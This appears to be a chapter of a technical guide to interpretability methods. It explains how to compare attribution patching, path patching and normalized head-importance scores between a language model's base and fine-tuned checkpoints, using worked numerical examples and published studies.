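1. Compute the estimates in both checkpoints with the same prompts, metric, patching direction and gradient method, and keep their signs.
2. Select the top 20 heads by absolute estimate in each checkpoint, and combine the two lists. Selecting them from the base model alone would favour heads that happen to be overestimated there.
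3. Add a random sample of the remaining heads. Between 32 and 64 is a reasonable start, since samples of that size gave Guided-AP most of its benefit on neurons.
4. Patch all the selected heads exactly in both checkpoints, on the same prompts, and average each head's exact and estimated effects over those prompts.
5. In each checkpoint, fit the line exact = intercept + slope × estimate, once for the top heads and once for the random sample. Record the scatter, which is the standard deviation of the exact effects around the line.

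A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean that the estimates have the right size on average. Suppose both intercepts are 0, but the slope is 1.0 in the base model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned model. A head whose estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 has a calibrated score of 0.9 in both checkpoints, so the apparent drop came from the approximation. If both slopes were 1.5, the estimates would be too small in both checkpoints, but their ratio would still be correct.

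The scatter limits what calibration can show about one head. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits in each checkpoint and the errors are independent, the difference between two calibrated scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14 logits. A change of 0.2 logits in one head's score would then be weak evidence of a real change, even if the slopes matched.

| Result of the fits | Scores to compare |
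|---|---|
| Same slope and intercept in both checkpoints, little scatter | The estimates, with the common slope applied if the size of a difference matters |
| Different slopes or intercepts, little scatter | Estimates converted with each checkpoint's own line |
| Large scatter in either checkpoint | Exact effects for every head that the claim names |
| Different lines for top heads and random sample | Exact effects for the top heads, and the random-sample line only for the rest |

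Plotting the points is also important, because one head with a very large effect can determine the slope. If leaving out that head changes the slope from 1.0 to 0.6, for example, the line can't be used to calibrate the other heads' estimates. Any head far from the line needs an exact score in both checkpoints. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small would probably be one of these. If a head in the random sample has a large exact effect, the estimates may have missed other important heads, and the researcher should enlarge the sample before concluding that fine-tuning created or removed any of them.

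## Comparing path patching scores

Path patching has no gradient error because it measures what the model does when an activation is changed. But a path's score depends on which parts of the network are allowed to respond to the change and on which activation replaces the original. These settings can affect two checkpoints differently, so even exact scores may not be comparable.

### The procedure, run by run

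Wang and colleagues used path patching to separate a head's effect on one later component from its effects on all the others. For example, a researcher might want to know how head 9 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small (the sender) influences the queries of the Name Mover Heads (the receiver). These queries help determine where the Name Mover Heads attend. The procedure takes four forward passes.

1. Run the corrupted prompt, which contains three unrelated names, and store the sender's output.
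2. Run the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's corrupted output inserted and every other head's output held at its clean value. The MLPs and normalization layers recompute as usual. Store the queries that the Name Mover Heads would compute from this altered stream.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, insert only the stored queries, and let everything after them recompute.

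The score is the resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route to the receiver that passes through another head. Four heads, including this one, had a large effect on the Name Mover Heads' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the Name Mover Heads attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

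The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case the fourth run computes only the last normalization and the unembedding. Wang and colleagues call this score a direct effect, but it differs from the effect of removing a head's write from the final stream, because path patching inserts a corrupted value instead and the MLPs after the sender recompute their outputs.

If the receiver is a head, later heads can also compensate in the fourth run, as some do when a researcher knocks out the Name Mover Heads. The amount of compensation can differ between checkpoints.

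### Patching any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their approach is to write out the whole network and give each path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f and g, and a residual stream computes

g(f(x) + x) + f(x) + x,

which has four paths. With separate copies of the input, this becomes

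g(f(x₃) + x₂) + f(x₁) + x₀.

To test the path through both layers, the researcher sets x₃ to the corrupted input and the other copies to the clean input. In Wang and colleagues' version, a single score covers several of these paths because it includes every route from the sender to the receiver that runs through MLPs.

Path effects do not generally add up to the total effect, even though each is exact. Let f double its input and g square its input, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 12 and the corrupted output is 0, so the total effect is 12. Corrupting x₃, x₂, x₁ and x₀ one at a time lowers the output by 8, 5, 2 and 1, which adds up to 16. A path's effect also depends on whether the other copies are clean or corrupted. Corrupting x₃ alone lowers the output by 8, but restoring it while the other three copies stay corrupted raises the output by only 4.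 Comparing checkpoints therefore requires the same patching direction in both, and a path's score is not a share of the total effect.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. The researcher corrupts all the other paths together and measures how far the output moves, for example by the absolute change in the loss or by KL divergence. These measures avoid the cancellation in signed averages, which give a score of zero to a path that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest.

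Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calculate the proportion explained by dividing the average movement by the movement when every path is corrupted, then subtracting the result from 1. In a two-layer model trained on web text, their first hypothesis about how two heads continue repeated sequences explained 28.2%. Adding paths from nearby tokens and for a second copying behaviour raised this to 73.5%.

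They warn that the proportion explained can be misleadingly high when the metric is the loss and the model is usually right with high confidence. Suppose the listed paths leave 0.5 nats unexplained in both checkpoints, but corrupting everything raises the loss by 2 nats in the base model and 5 nats in the more confident fine-tuned model. The proportion explained then rises from 75% to 90%, although the unexplained loss is the same.

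### Which layers may respond

A head's path patching score can change between checkpoints when later MLPs are recomputed but stay the same when they are frozen. For example, a head might add 1.0 to the logit difference directly, while a later MLP adds another 0.5 in response to the head's output. If fine-tuning raises the MLP's response to 1.0, the head's score stays at 1.0 with the MLPs frozen but rises from 1.5 to 2.0 with them recomputed. Running both settings shows that the change is in the MLP's response.

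*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* shows how large this effect can be in a trained model. The task is to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The metric is the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid years. The corrupted prompt replaces the last two digits of the start year with "01". The study treats each MLP as a separate step in a path, so it can patch an MLP's direct connection to the output without altering the MLPs after it.

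| MLP layer | Drop in metric, direct connection patched | Drop in metric, connections through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

With later MLPs frozen, layer 10 appears four times as important as layer 8. A comparison that used only direct connections would leave out much of layer 8's contribution, and any change in that contribution during fine-tuning could go unnoticed.

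The receiver's normalization scale can also be frozen or recomputed. In the earlier two-write example, b = (0, 4) lengthens the stream without favoring either answer, and the logit difference is 6. Replacing b with a corrupted value of (0, 3) has no effect if the scale is frozen, but raises the logit difference by 1.07, to 7.07, if the scale is recomputed. In the second checkpoint, where b was twice as long and the readout larger, replacing (0, 8) with (0, 6) again has no effect with the scale frozen, but raises the logit difference by 1.64, from 6 to 7.64, with the scale recomputed.

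If the receiver is a head's query, a larger scale shrinks the query and flattens the head's attention, so a sender can affect where the head attends without writing anything specific to that head. Wang and colleagues recompute the scale, which is the better default because it matches what the model does. Repeating the test with the scale frozen at its clean value indicates how much of a difference between checkpoints depends on the scale.

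### Corrupted values, means and zeros

The replacement activation sets the baseline for the score, so a change in the baseline can look like a change in the path. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −1 on a corrupted prompt with the names' roles reversed, for a mean of 1. Fine-tuning then makes the head favour "Mary" by 1 more on every prompt, regardless of who gives the drink. Its contributions become 4 and 0, with a mean of 2. The table shows how much each replacement lowers the logit difference, with the normalization scale held fixed.

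| Replacement | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Mean from the same checkpoint | 2 | 2 |
| Mean from the base model | 2 | 3 |
| Zero | 3 | 4 |

The head distinguishes the two prompts exactly as well as before, but only replacements from the same checkpoint show this. The score from replacing with zeros correctly reflects a larger write, but the increase does not depend on the prompt. The base model's mean is a poor baseline for the fine-tuned model because it lacks the new constant and may be the wrong size if activation norms have changed.

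The means also have to come from the same prompts in both checkpoints. If the fine-tuned model's mean came from its own training data, where "Mary" was the answer three times out of four, the mean would be 3 and the score would be only 1.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. For their knockouts, they instead replaced the output with its mean over prompts with three unrelated names. A mean over the ordinary task prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the answer. They also took a separate mean for each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

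Patching can identify different heads depending on how the prompt is corrupted. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that 42-", which the model usually continues with another number. They corrupted the number in the prompt by either adding random noise to its embedding or substituting a different number, and patched one head at a time.

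| Patched | Chance of a numerical continuation, random noise | Chance of a numerical continuation, different number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Head 6 in layer 5 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 1 in layer 6 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

They speculate that the two heads help recognize that the token before the hyphen is a number. Substituting a different number preserves that information, so only the noise reveals the heads' role. A head could therefore lose this role during fine-tuning without changing scores that use number-for-number substitution.

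### Unequal corruption

The same corrupted prompt can reduce a sender's contribution by different amounts in the two checkpoints. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Paul", so that either "Mary" or "John" could receive the drink. The base model favours neither name, and the sender's contribution to the logit difference falls from 2 to 0. The fine-tuned model has learned that the person named first usually receives the gift, so it still favours "Mary" on the corrupted prompt, and the sender's contribution falls only from 2 to 1. The path score is half as large after fine-tuning, although the sender contributes as much as before on the clean prompt and its connection to the output is no weaker.

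The score reflects a real change in the fine-tuned head's behavior on the corrupted prompt, but that doesn't mean the path matters less for the clean answer.

The corruption can also change more than the researcher intended. In the greater-than task, "01" was meant only to give the heads that read the start year a different value. An appendix to the study reports that these heads also attend less to the start year when it is "01". Patching their queries and keys with the "01" prompts lowered the circuit's performance by 15%, even though the heads should attend to the same position in both prompts. If fine-tuning changed how strongly the heads attend to "01", scores for paths into them could change even if they handled ordinary years as before.

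To check for unequal corruption, a researcher can record two measurements in each checkpoint, the metric on the corrupted prompt and the change in the sender's contribution at the receiver. For a direct path to the output, the second measurement is the change in the sender's write, projected onto the readout direction and divided by the scale. For a path into a head's queries, it is the change in the head's attention scores. The norm of the activation difference is a poor substitute because function-preserving rewrites can change it.

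If the corrupted prompt leaves a logit difference of 0 in one checkpoint and 2 in the other, a corruption that reverses the answer in both allows a fairer comparison. Dividing each score by the size of the sender's change is valid only if the receiver responds linearly, and attention often does not.

### Path patching against the logit lens

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* used path patching to compare logit lens projections with direct effects, and found that they agreed in pattern but not in magnitude. The logit lens multiplies a component's output by the unembedding and ignores the final normalization. The study patched the direct connection from individual neurons in MLP layer 10 to the output and recorded the change in the logit of each possible end year. The patterns matched for the three most important neurons and for the sum over the top ten, and patching all ten together gave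 the same result as adding their separate effects.

For a single neuron, there is a simple reason for this agreement. Let a be the neuron's activation on the clean prompt, a₀₁ its activation on the corrupted prompt, v the projection of its output weights onto the unembedding column for a given year, and s the normalization scale. If the gains are folded in and the scale is fixed, then

logit lens = a × v, and path patching effect = (a − a₀₁) × v / s.

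For a given start year, the two scores multiply the same list of values of v by different numbers, so their patterns over end years must match. The study also reports that its results for whole heads and MLPs reproduce, which is more informative because the outputs of these components can change direction between prompts.

The two scores can also change by different amounts across checkpoints. Suppose a stays at 4 while fine-tuning raises a₀₁ from 1 to 2 and s from 20 to 25. The logit lens score doesn't change, but the path patching effect falls 47%, from 0.15v to 0.08v. The drop comes partly from the corrupted prompt and partly from the scale.

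### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

The most detailed use of path patching across fine-tuned models does not rely on the size of path scores. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The fine-tuned versions were Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA. Both arithmetic models answered 82% of the prompts correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

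Prakash and colleagues began the search in Llama-7B, using 300 prompts and corrupted versions with random objects, box labels and questions. They scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the correct object, (p_patched − p_original) / p_original. Working backwards from the output, they found four groups of heads. Heads at the last position attend to the correct object and copy it to the output, and three earlier groups supply the information those heads use to locate it.

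These scores would be hard to compare between models because, like other scores based on probability, they depend on the model's confidence. They also have no natural cut-off for including heads. Prakash and colleagues chose 90 heads, then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72.

They then tested these 72 heads in all four models by replacing the outputs of all the other heads with averages, leaving the MLPs in place, and measuring accuracy on 500 prompts. They also repeated the search in Goat-7B, found a circuit of 175 heads, and tested it in every model.

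| Model | Full model | 72-head circuit from Llama-7B | 175-head circuit from Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

The base model's circuit recovers 97% of Vicuna's accuracy and 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. This recovery is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar path scores would be, because accuracy means the same thing in every model and does not depend on confidence. But it shows only that these heads are enough for most of the task. When Prakash and colleagues removed the heads that copy the object, the circuit's accuracy in Llama-7B fell to 0 while the full model still reached 19%, so heads outside the circuit can also do part of the task.

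Prakash and colleagues infer from the larger circuit that fine-tuning added components to the mechanism, but their results make this doubtful. They started the search in Goat-7B with 200 heads instead of 90, so they were likely to find a larger circuit. Switching from the smaller circuit to the larger one also raises accuracy by 11 percentage points in Llama-7B, compared with 8 in Goat-7B, so many of the additional heads must have been useful before fine-tuning. The larger circuit also does not fully contain the smaller one, since only 54 of the original 72 heads reappear in the same group.

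The functional tests check what the heads do. In one test, the original prompt is a question about the first box, and a second prompt, with different objects and labels, is a question about the third. If heads carry the position of the answer, inserting their outputs from the second prompt should make the model name the third object in the original prompt. Prakash and colleagues used tests like this in Llama-7B to identify heads that carry the position and heads that carry the object itself. These heads had the same functions in all three fine-tuned models, where the heads that carry the object performed better than in the base model. The unchanged functions are more direct evidence of a preserved mechanism than the recovered accuracy, which could be high even if the heads had exchanged roles.

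Finally, they inserted head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same prompts. The outputs of the heads that copy the object alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The outputs of the heads that pass on its position also improved accuracy substantially. The activations were therefore compatible enough to transfer, although fine-tuning could have changed their norms or directions. However, the experiment does not show that the copying heads themselves improved. Their outputs reflect any improvements earlier in the fine-tuned model, so better position information alone could have produced the same result.

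## Choosing a normalization

Even after all these checks, a one-logit effect may not mean the same thing in both checkpoints. If the clean-corrupted gap is 2 logits in one checkpoint and 5 in the other, a 1-logit effect is half the gap in the first but a fifth of it in the second. Researchers therefore usually divide each score by another quantity measured in the same checkpoint. The choice of divisor can determine whether a head appears to gain or lose importance.

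Suppose a researcher patches one head on the indirect-object task before and after fine-tuning. The score is the drop in the logit difference when the head's corrupted output replaces its clean one.

| Measurement | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the head | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Logit difference, clean prompt | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Logit difference, corrupted prompt | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Clean-corrupted gap | 2.0 | 5.0 |
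| Sum of the absolute scores of all heads | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Largest score of any other head | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation of the head's average score on batches of unrelated prompts (mean 0) | 0.1 | 0.25 |

These numbers give six different comparisons.

| Normalization | Formula | Question it answers | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | score | How many logits does the head account for? | 0.8 | 1.5 |
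| Clean logit difference | score / clean logit difference | How much of the preference for "Mary" on this prompt depends on the head? | 50% | 60% |
| Gap | score / (clean − corrupted) | How much of the response to the changed detail depends on the head? | 40% | 30% |
| Share | absolute score / sum of absolute scores | How large is the head's effect compared with those of all heads? | 20% | 25% |
| Rank | position after sorting | How many heads have a larger effect? | 2nd | 2nd |
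| Standardized score | (score − null mean) / null standard deviation | How far does the head stand out from scores unrelated to the task? | 8 | 6 |

All six results are correct, but they measure different things. The raw score, which rises by 88%, is useful for predicting the effect of an intervention. In the fine-tuned model, patching this head lowers the logit difference from 2.5 to 1.0. But the raw score is a poor guide to whether the head does a larger share of the task, because the gap has grown 2.5-fold. If fine-tuning had only multiplied every logit by 2.5, the head would score 2.0 instead of 1.5.

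The head's fraction of the gap falls while its share of the absolute total rises because positive and negative head scores cancel less after fine-tuning. If the head scores add up to the gap, the base model's positive scores total 3.0 and its negative scores −1.0, which gives a gap of 2.0 and an absolute total of 4.0. The fine-tuned model's totals are 5.5 and −0.5, which gives a gap of 5.0 and an absolute total of 6.0. The gap grows by a larger factor than the absolute total, so the head can account for less of the gap and more of the total.

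### Fractions of the clean difference and of the gap

The clean logit difference includes any preference for "Mary" that does not depend on who gives the drink. Averaged over the two prompts, this preference is 0.6 logits in the base model and 0 in the fine-tuned model. It raises the base model's clean difference relative to its gap, so the head's fraction of the clean difference rises from 50% to 60% after fine-tuning while its fraction of the gap falls. The gap cancels this preference, so it is the better divisor for a claim about how the model uses the changed detail.

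*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a metric called the fractional logit difference decrease on the indirect-object task, which divides by the clean logit difference. A patch that moved the fine-tuned model's logit difference from 2.5 to −2.5 would score 200% on this metric but 100% as a fraction of the gap, so two papers can report very different percentages for the same effect.

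When researchers patch clean activations into the corrupted run, they usually write the fraction of the gap as a recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies this formula to a model that chooses among ten confidence levels. One of its metrics is the logit of the original level minus the mean logit of the other nine, which shows that the formula also works when there is no single wrong answer.

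Recovery can exceed 100%, because a run that mixes activations from both prompts can respond more strongly than a run on either prompt alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched Pythia-410M's residual stream at the adjective and verb of a film review and recovered 120.3% of the gap at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Patching every position of one layer must recover exactly 100% if the two prompts have the same length, because everything after that layer then receives the other prompt's activations. This is a useful test of the code for both checkpoints.

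Some formulas penalize overshoot. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, score a patch as

match = 1 − |gap − effect| / |gap|.

Patches that recover 80% and 120% of the gap both have a match of 80%. This is sensible for finding heads that reproduce the effect accurately, but it could hide a large change between checkpoints. If fine-tuning raised a head's effect from 80% to 120% of the gap, the match would stay the same.

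### Small gaps

If the gap is 0.2 logits, an error of 0.1 logits in the score becomes an error of 50 percentage points in the fraction. With the fine-tuned model's gap of 5.0, the same error is 2 points. Errors in the gap also affect the fraction. A score of 0.08 is 40% of a gap of 0.2, but if the true gap could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the fraction could be from 27% to 80%.

Li and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their own normalized scores, and the possible error grows as the gap shrinks. Their experiments show how much the gap can vary within one model. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, either 50 or 150 of them B and the rest C, and measured how the number of Bs changed the logit difference between the words "various" and "successful". They then searched for small sets of heads that carried this effect and removed those heads. The last column of the table is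 the gap multiplied by the fraction removed, assuming the removal did not reverse the effect.

| Order of the symbols | Gap in logits | Heads removed | Fraction of the gap removed | Logits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 90.6% | 0.22 |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 65.5% | 1.29 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 91.6% | 1.52 |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 86.6% | 2.76 |

The single head in the first row seems to have a larger effect than the twelve heads in the second when effects are measured as a fraction of the gap, although the twelve remove about six times as many logits. An error of 0.1 logits would shift the fraction by 42 percentage points in the first row and 3 in the last. The same could happen when comparing checkpoints if the base model barely performs the task, as it might early in pretraining.

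Averaging the fractions from individual prompt pairs can make the problem worse. Suppose the base model is tested on two pairs, with gaps of 0.2 and 3.8 and scores of 0.2 and 1.4. Dividing the average score by the average gap gives 40%, but averaging the two fractions, 100% and 37%, gives 68%. If an error raises the 0.2 score to 0.3, these results become 42.5% and 93%. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide the average score by the average gap, which is safer. They also keep a task for a given model only if it has at least 20 independent test pairs and the 95% confidence interval for its average gap lies above zero.

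A researcher who drops prompts with small gaps should drop the same ones for both checkpoints, so that the two averages come from the same prompts. Keeping only prompts with a large gap in both checkpoints excludes those on which fine-tuning taught the model something new, so the researcher should also report how many were dropped.

A guard against division by zero does not solve the problem of small gaps between the clean and corrupted logit differences. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) includes code for a normalized logit difference that replaces a gap of exactly 0 with 1. This leaves a gap of 0.001 unchanged, and when it does replace a gap, the result is in logits instead of a fraction. The code also divides by the absolute value of the gap, so that a search for important components does not favour those that make a wrong answer worse. But if the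 logit difference is −1 on the clean prompt and +1 on the corrupted one, a patch that fully restores the clean behaviour scores −1 instead of 1. For checkpoint comparisons, where the base model may get many prompts wrong, a signed gap averaged over prompts is easier to interpret.

### Shares within a layer and over the whole model

A head's share can be computed over its layer or over the whole model, and the two can change in opposite directions. Suppose the absolute scores in the head's layer add up to 1.0 in the base model and 3.0 after fine-tuning. The head's share of its layer falls from 80% to 50%, although its share of the model rises from 20% to 25%. The two are linked by

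share of model = share of layer × layer's share of model,

which gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after it. The layer as a whole has become more important, but the head's neighbours have grown faster than the head. A share within the layer suits a claim about how heads in one layer divide the work, while a claim about the whole task needs the share over the model.

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) combines both levels by computing each head's relative contribution within its layer and adding a normalized weight for the layer, so that heads in different layers can be compared. These contributions keep their signs, and the paper notes that a score near zero can mean that opposing influences cancel. Cancellation is also a problem when a signed total is used as the denominator. In the extreme case of gradient scores with a zero baseline,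 the total over all writes is always zero (see the chapter on activation norms). In practice, the small constant in the normalization layer and rounding errors may leave a total such as 0.001, and dividing by it would turn a score of 0.8 into 800.

Taking absolute values avoids this, but no single write can have a share above 50%, because the scores sum to zero and so the positive and negative scores have the same total size. In the earlier example with two writes, a and b, each write's share is 50% in both checkpoints, even though b doubled in length.

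Small errors also add up in an absolute total. If a model has 1,000 heads with no true effect and their estimates are off by 0.002 on average, they add 2.0 to the total. The base model's total would then be 6.0 instead of 4.0, and the head's share would fall from 20% to 13%. Averaging each head's score over the prompts before taking absolute values reduces this noise. But heads that help on half the prompts and hurt equally on the other half then drop out of the total, so the order of these two steps has to be the same for both checkpoints. The set of components also has to be the same, since adding the MLPs to the total lowers every head's share.

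Comparing a score with a specific alternative can be clearer than comparing it with a total. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tests whether training makes models attend more selectively to the object an instruction refers to. Its measure, computed within each checkpoint, is the log of the ratio of attention to that object to average attention to the other candidates. If attention to the target doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 and average attention to the others doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the ratio stays at 2, which correctly shows that the model has not become more selective. The measure rose with training in all four of the paper's comparisons. The paper cautions that this average rise does not mean the measure can predict which individual instructions a model will follow. Averaging over heads could also hide opposite changes in individual heads.

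Scores from two models may not be comparable even if both range from 0 to 1. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) classifies a head in the early layers as perceptual if the share of its attention on the image exceeds a threshold, which is 0.22 for Ocean-R1 and 0.30 for R1-Onevision. Both models descend from Qwen2.5-VL, but an early-layer head with a share of 0.25 would count as perceptual only in Ocean-R1. A count of heads above a threshold therefore needs to be reported with the threshold. These thresholds are tuned settings, so the difference between them is not evidence that training changed the heads.

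Another kind of share measures how much of a model's computation comes from fine-tuning. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, pass the fine-tuned model's residual stream through each layer of both the base and the fine-tuned model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. They add up each component over the layers at the last token and compute

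TuCo = length of fine-tuning sum / (length of pre-training sum + length of fine-tuning sum).

They use TuCo mainly to compare prompts within one pair of models, and found lower values on prompts where attacks on the model's safety training succeeded. But TuCo does not measure a change in function. Suppose the "fine-tuned" model is the base model with every write doubled, which leaves the model's outputs the same. The base layers normalize the doubled stream and produce their original outputs, while the rewritten layers produce outputs twice as large. Both components then have the same length, so TuCo is 0.5.

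### Ranks and patterns

Ranks don't change under any transformation that preserves the order of the heads, so they remove more distortions than division does. But they discard the size of every difference. The head in the example stays in second place, and would still be second if its score had fallen to 0.1 and all the smaller scores had fallen below that. Ranks are most useful for the few heads with clearly separated scores, since small errors can reorder the many heads whose scores are near zero.

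To compare the whole pattern of scores instead of one head, researchers can compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores. Like a share, it does not change when every score in a list is multiplied by the same positive number. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) computes it for input-word scores in models fine-tuned in three ways. For its plots, it divides the scores on each sample by the largest absolute score in any of the three models, which keeps differences in size between the models visible. Dividing each model's scores by that model's own maximum would remove these differences, so it is appropriate only if the plot is meant to show patterns alone.

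### Standardized scores

A standardized score compares a head's score with a null distribution of scores that do not reflect the head's supposed role. These scores can come from random heads, random directions in the residual stream or unrelated prompts. The researcher has to produce the null distribution separately in each checkpoint, with the same scoring method. In the example, the head's effect on the task grows in logits after fine-tuning but becomes less distinctive. Its standardized score falls from 8 to 6 standard deviations because the head also affects unrelated prompts more strongly.

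The result depends heavily on the null distribution. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most reduced the log probability of the correct word on a copying task. On new examples, removing one of these heads lowered that log probability by 0.412 nats on average. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

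| Null distribution | Average drop | Middle 90% of the draws | Standardized score of the selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads from any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 | about 9 |
| Heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 | about 12 |

The last column, which is not Huang's, estimates the standard deviation from the middle 90% of the draws, assuming they follow a normal distribution. The same heads with the same effects are 9 or 12 standard deviations above the average, depending on which kind of heads the null distribution comes from. If that kind differed between checkpoints, a change from 9 to 12 would not be evidence that the heads' effects had changed. The draws take no extra forward passes, because Huang resampled scores already computed for all 144 heads.

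Comparing heads against random heads is stricter when the random heads match them more closely. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) draws random heads from any layer, from the same layer, or from the same layer with a similar amount of attention to the image. The number of draws limits how low the p-value can go, however large the effect. A set of heads that beats all 20 of 20 draws has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05, while 250 draws allow a p-value as low as 0.004.

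Standard deviations can mislead when a few random heads have large effects. If 99 random heads score 0 and one scores 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a head that scores 0.5 is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would produce a value that high about once in two million draws, but here one random head in a hundred exceeds it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found broad tails in several of its distributions for random sets of heads in Llama and Mistral models, so the concern is realistic. Reporting the percentage of random heads that score higher avoids assuming a normal distribution.

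In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each model. They add a vector to the residual stream and measure how far this shifts the log probability of one answer relative to another. To make the interventions comparable, they scale the vector to the same fraction of the stream's typical length in each model. They set the threshold for a notable effect at the 95th percentile of the shifts from random directions. The threshold was 0.177 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.111 for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.083 for Ministral-3-3B. A shift of 0.15 would therefore be notable in Qwen3.5-2B and Ministral-3-3B but not in Qwen3-1.7B.

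The twofold range also shows that matching activation sizes was not enough to make the effects comparable. Jing and colleagues conclude that their results support contrasts within each model, but not comparisons of absolute rates between models. Their models differ in architecture or training data, so two checkpoints of one model would probably have closer thresholds, but the difference between them still has to be measured.

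### What dividing by a constant can remove

Dividing every score in a checkpoint by the same number can remove only a factor that all the scores share. Suppose two heads score 0.8 and 0.4 in the base model and 1.5 and 0.4 after fine-tuning. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 3.75, and no common divisor can change that. But the divisor affects which head seems to have changed. Without one, the first head's score rises and the second's stays the same. If the fine-tuned scores are divided by 1.875, the first stays at 0.8 and the second falls to about 0.21. We can't tell from the scores alone which description is right, so the choice of divisor needs an independent reason, such as a measured change in the gap.

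The distortion must also scale the divisor by the same factor as the scores. Suppose a function-preserving rewrite doubles every write, and a score omits the normalization scale. The head's score rises from 0.8 to 1.6, but the gap stays at 2.0 because the outputs have not changed. Dividing by the gap then gives 80% instead of 40%, whereas dividing by the sum of absolute scores leaves the head's share unchanged because that sum doubles too. Similarly, suppose attribution patching is accurate in the base model but gives half the true effect for every head after fine-tuning. The gap comes from forward passes and has no gradient error, so every head's fraction of the gap appears to halve, while its share of the summed scores stays the same.

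Dividing by the gap does not remove saturation of the metric, even when the gap uses the same metric. In the earlier two-token example, one head supplies 0.5 of a logit difference of 2. If the logit difference on the corrupted prompt is −2, the head accounts for 12.5% of the gap in logits, and this fraction stays the same after fine-tuning doubles every logit. In probabilities, its fraction of the gap falls from 8.3% to 3.1%.

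The table shows which normalizations remove each confound. For standardized scores, it assumes a null distribution of random heads scored on the same prompts.

| Confound | Raw score | Divided by clean difference or gap | Share | Rank | Standardized score | Direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform norm rescaling, if the score omits the normalization scale | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Include the scale |
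| Uniform logit rescaling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Divide by the gap |
| Metric saturation | No | No | Only for gradient scores on one prompt | Only on one prompt | Only for gradient scores on one prompt | Use the logit difference |
| Uneven norm growth | No | No | Only growth that all heads share | Only growth that all heads share | Only growth that all heads share | Report the direct effect alongside DLA |
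| Readout rotation | No | No | No | No | No | Split the change in DLA |
| Unequal gradient error | No | No | Only a factor that all heads share | Only a factor that all heads share | Only a factor that all heads share | Calibrate with exact patching |

Saturation can be removed on a single prompt because the same curve relates logit difference to probability for every head. The gradient score for probability equals the gradient score for the logit difference times a number that depends only on the prompt, so this number cancels when scores are expressed as shares. Exact effects are not proportional, but a patch that lowers the logit difference more also lowers the probability more, so the signed effects keep the same order. Neither result holds after averaging over prompts with different levels of confidence.

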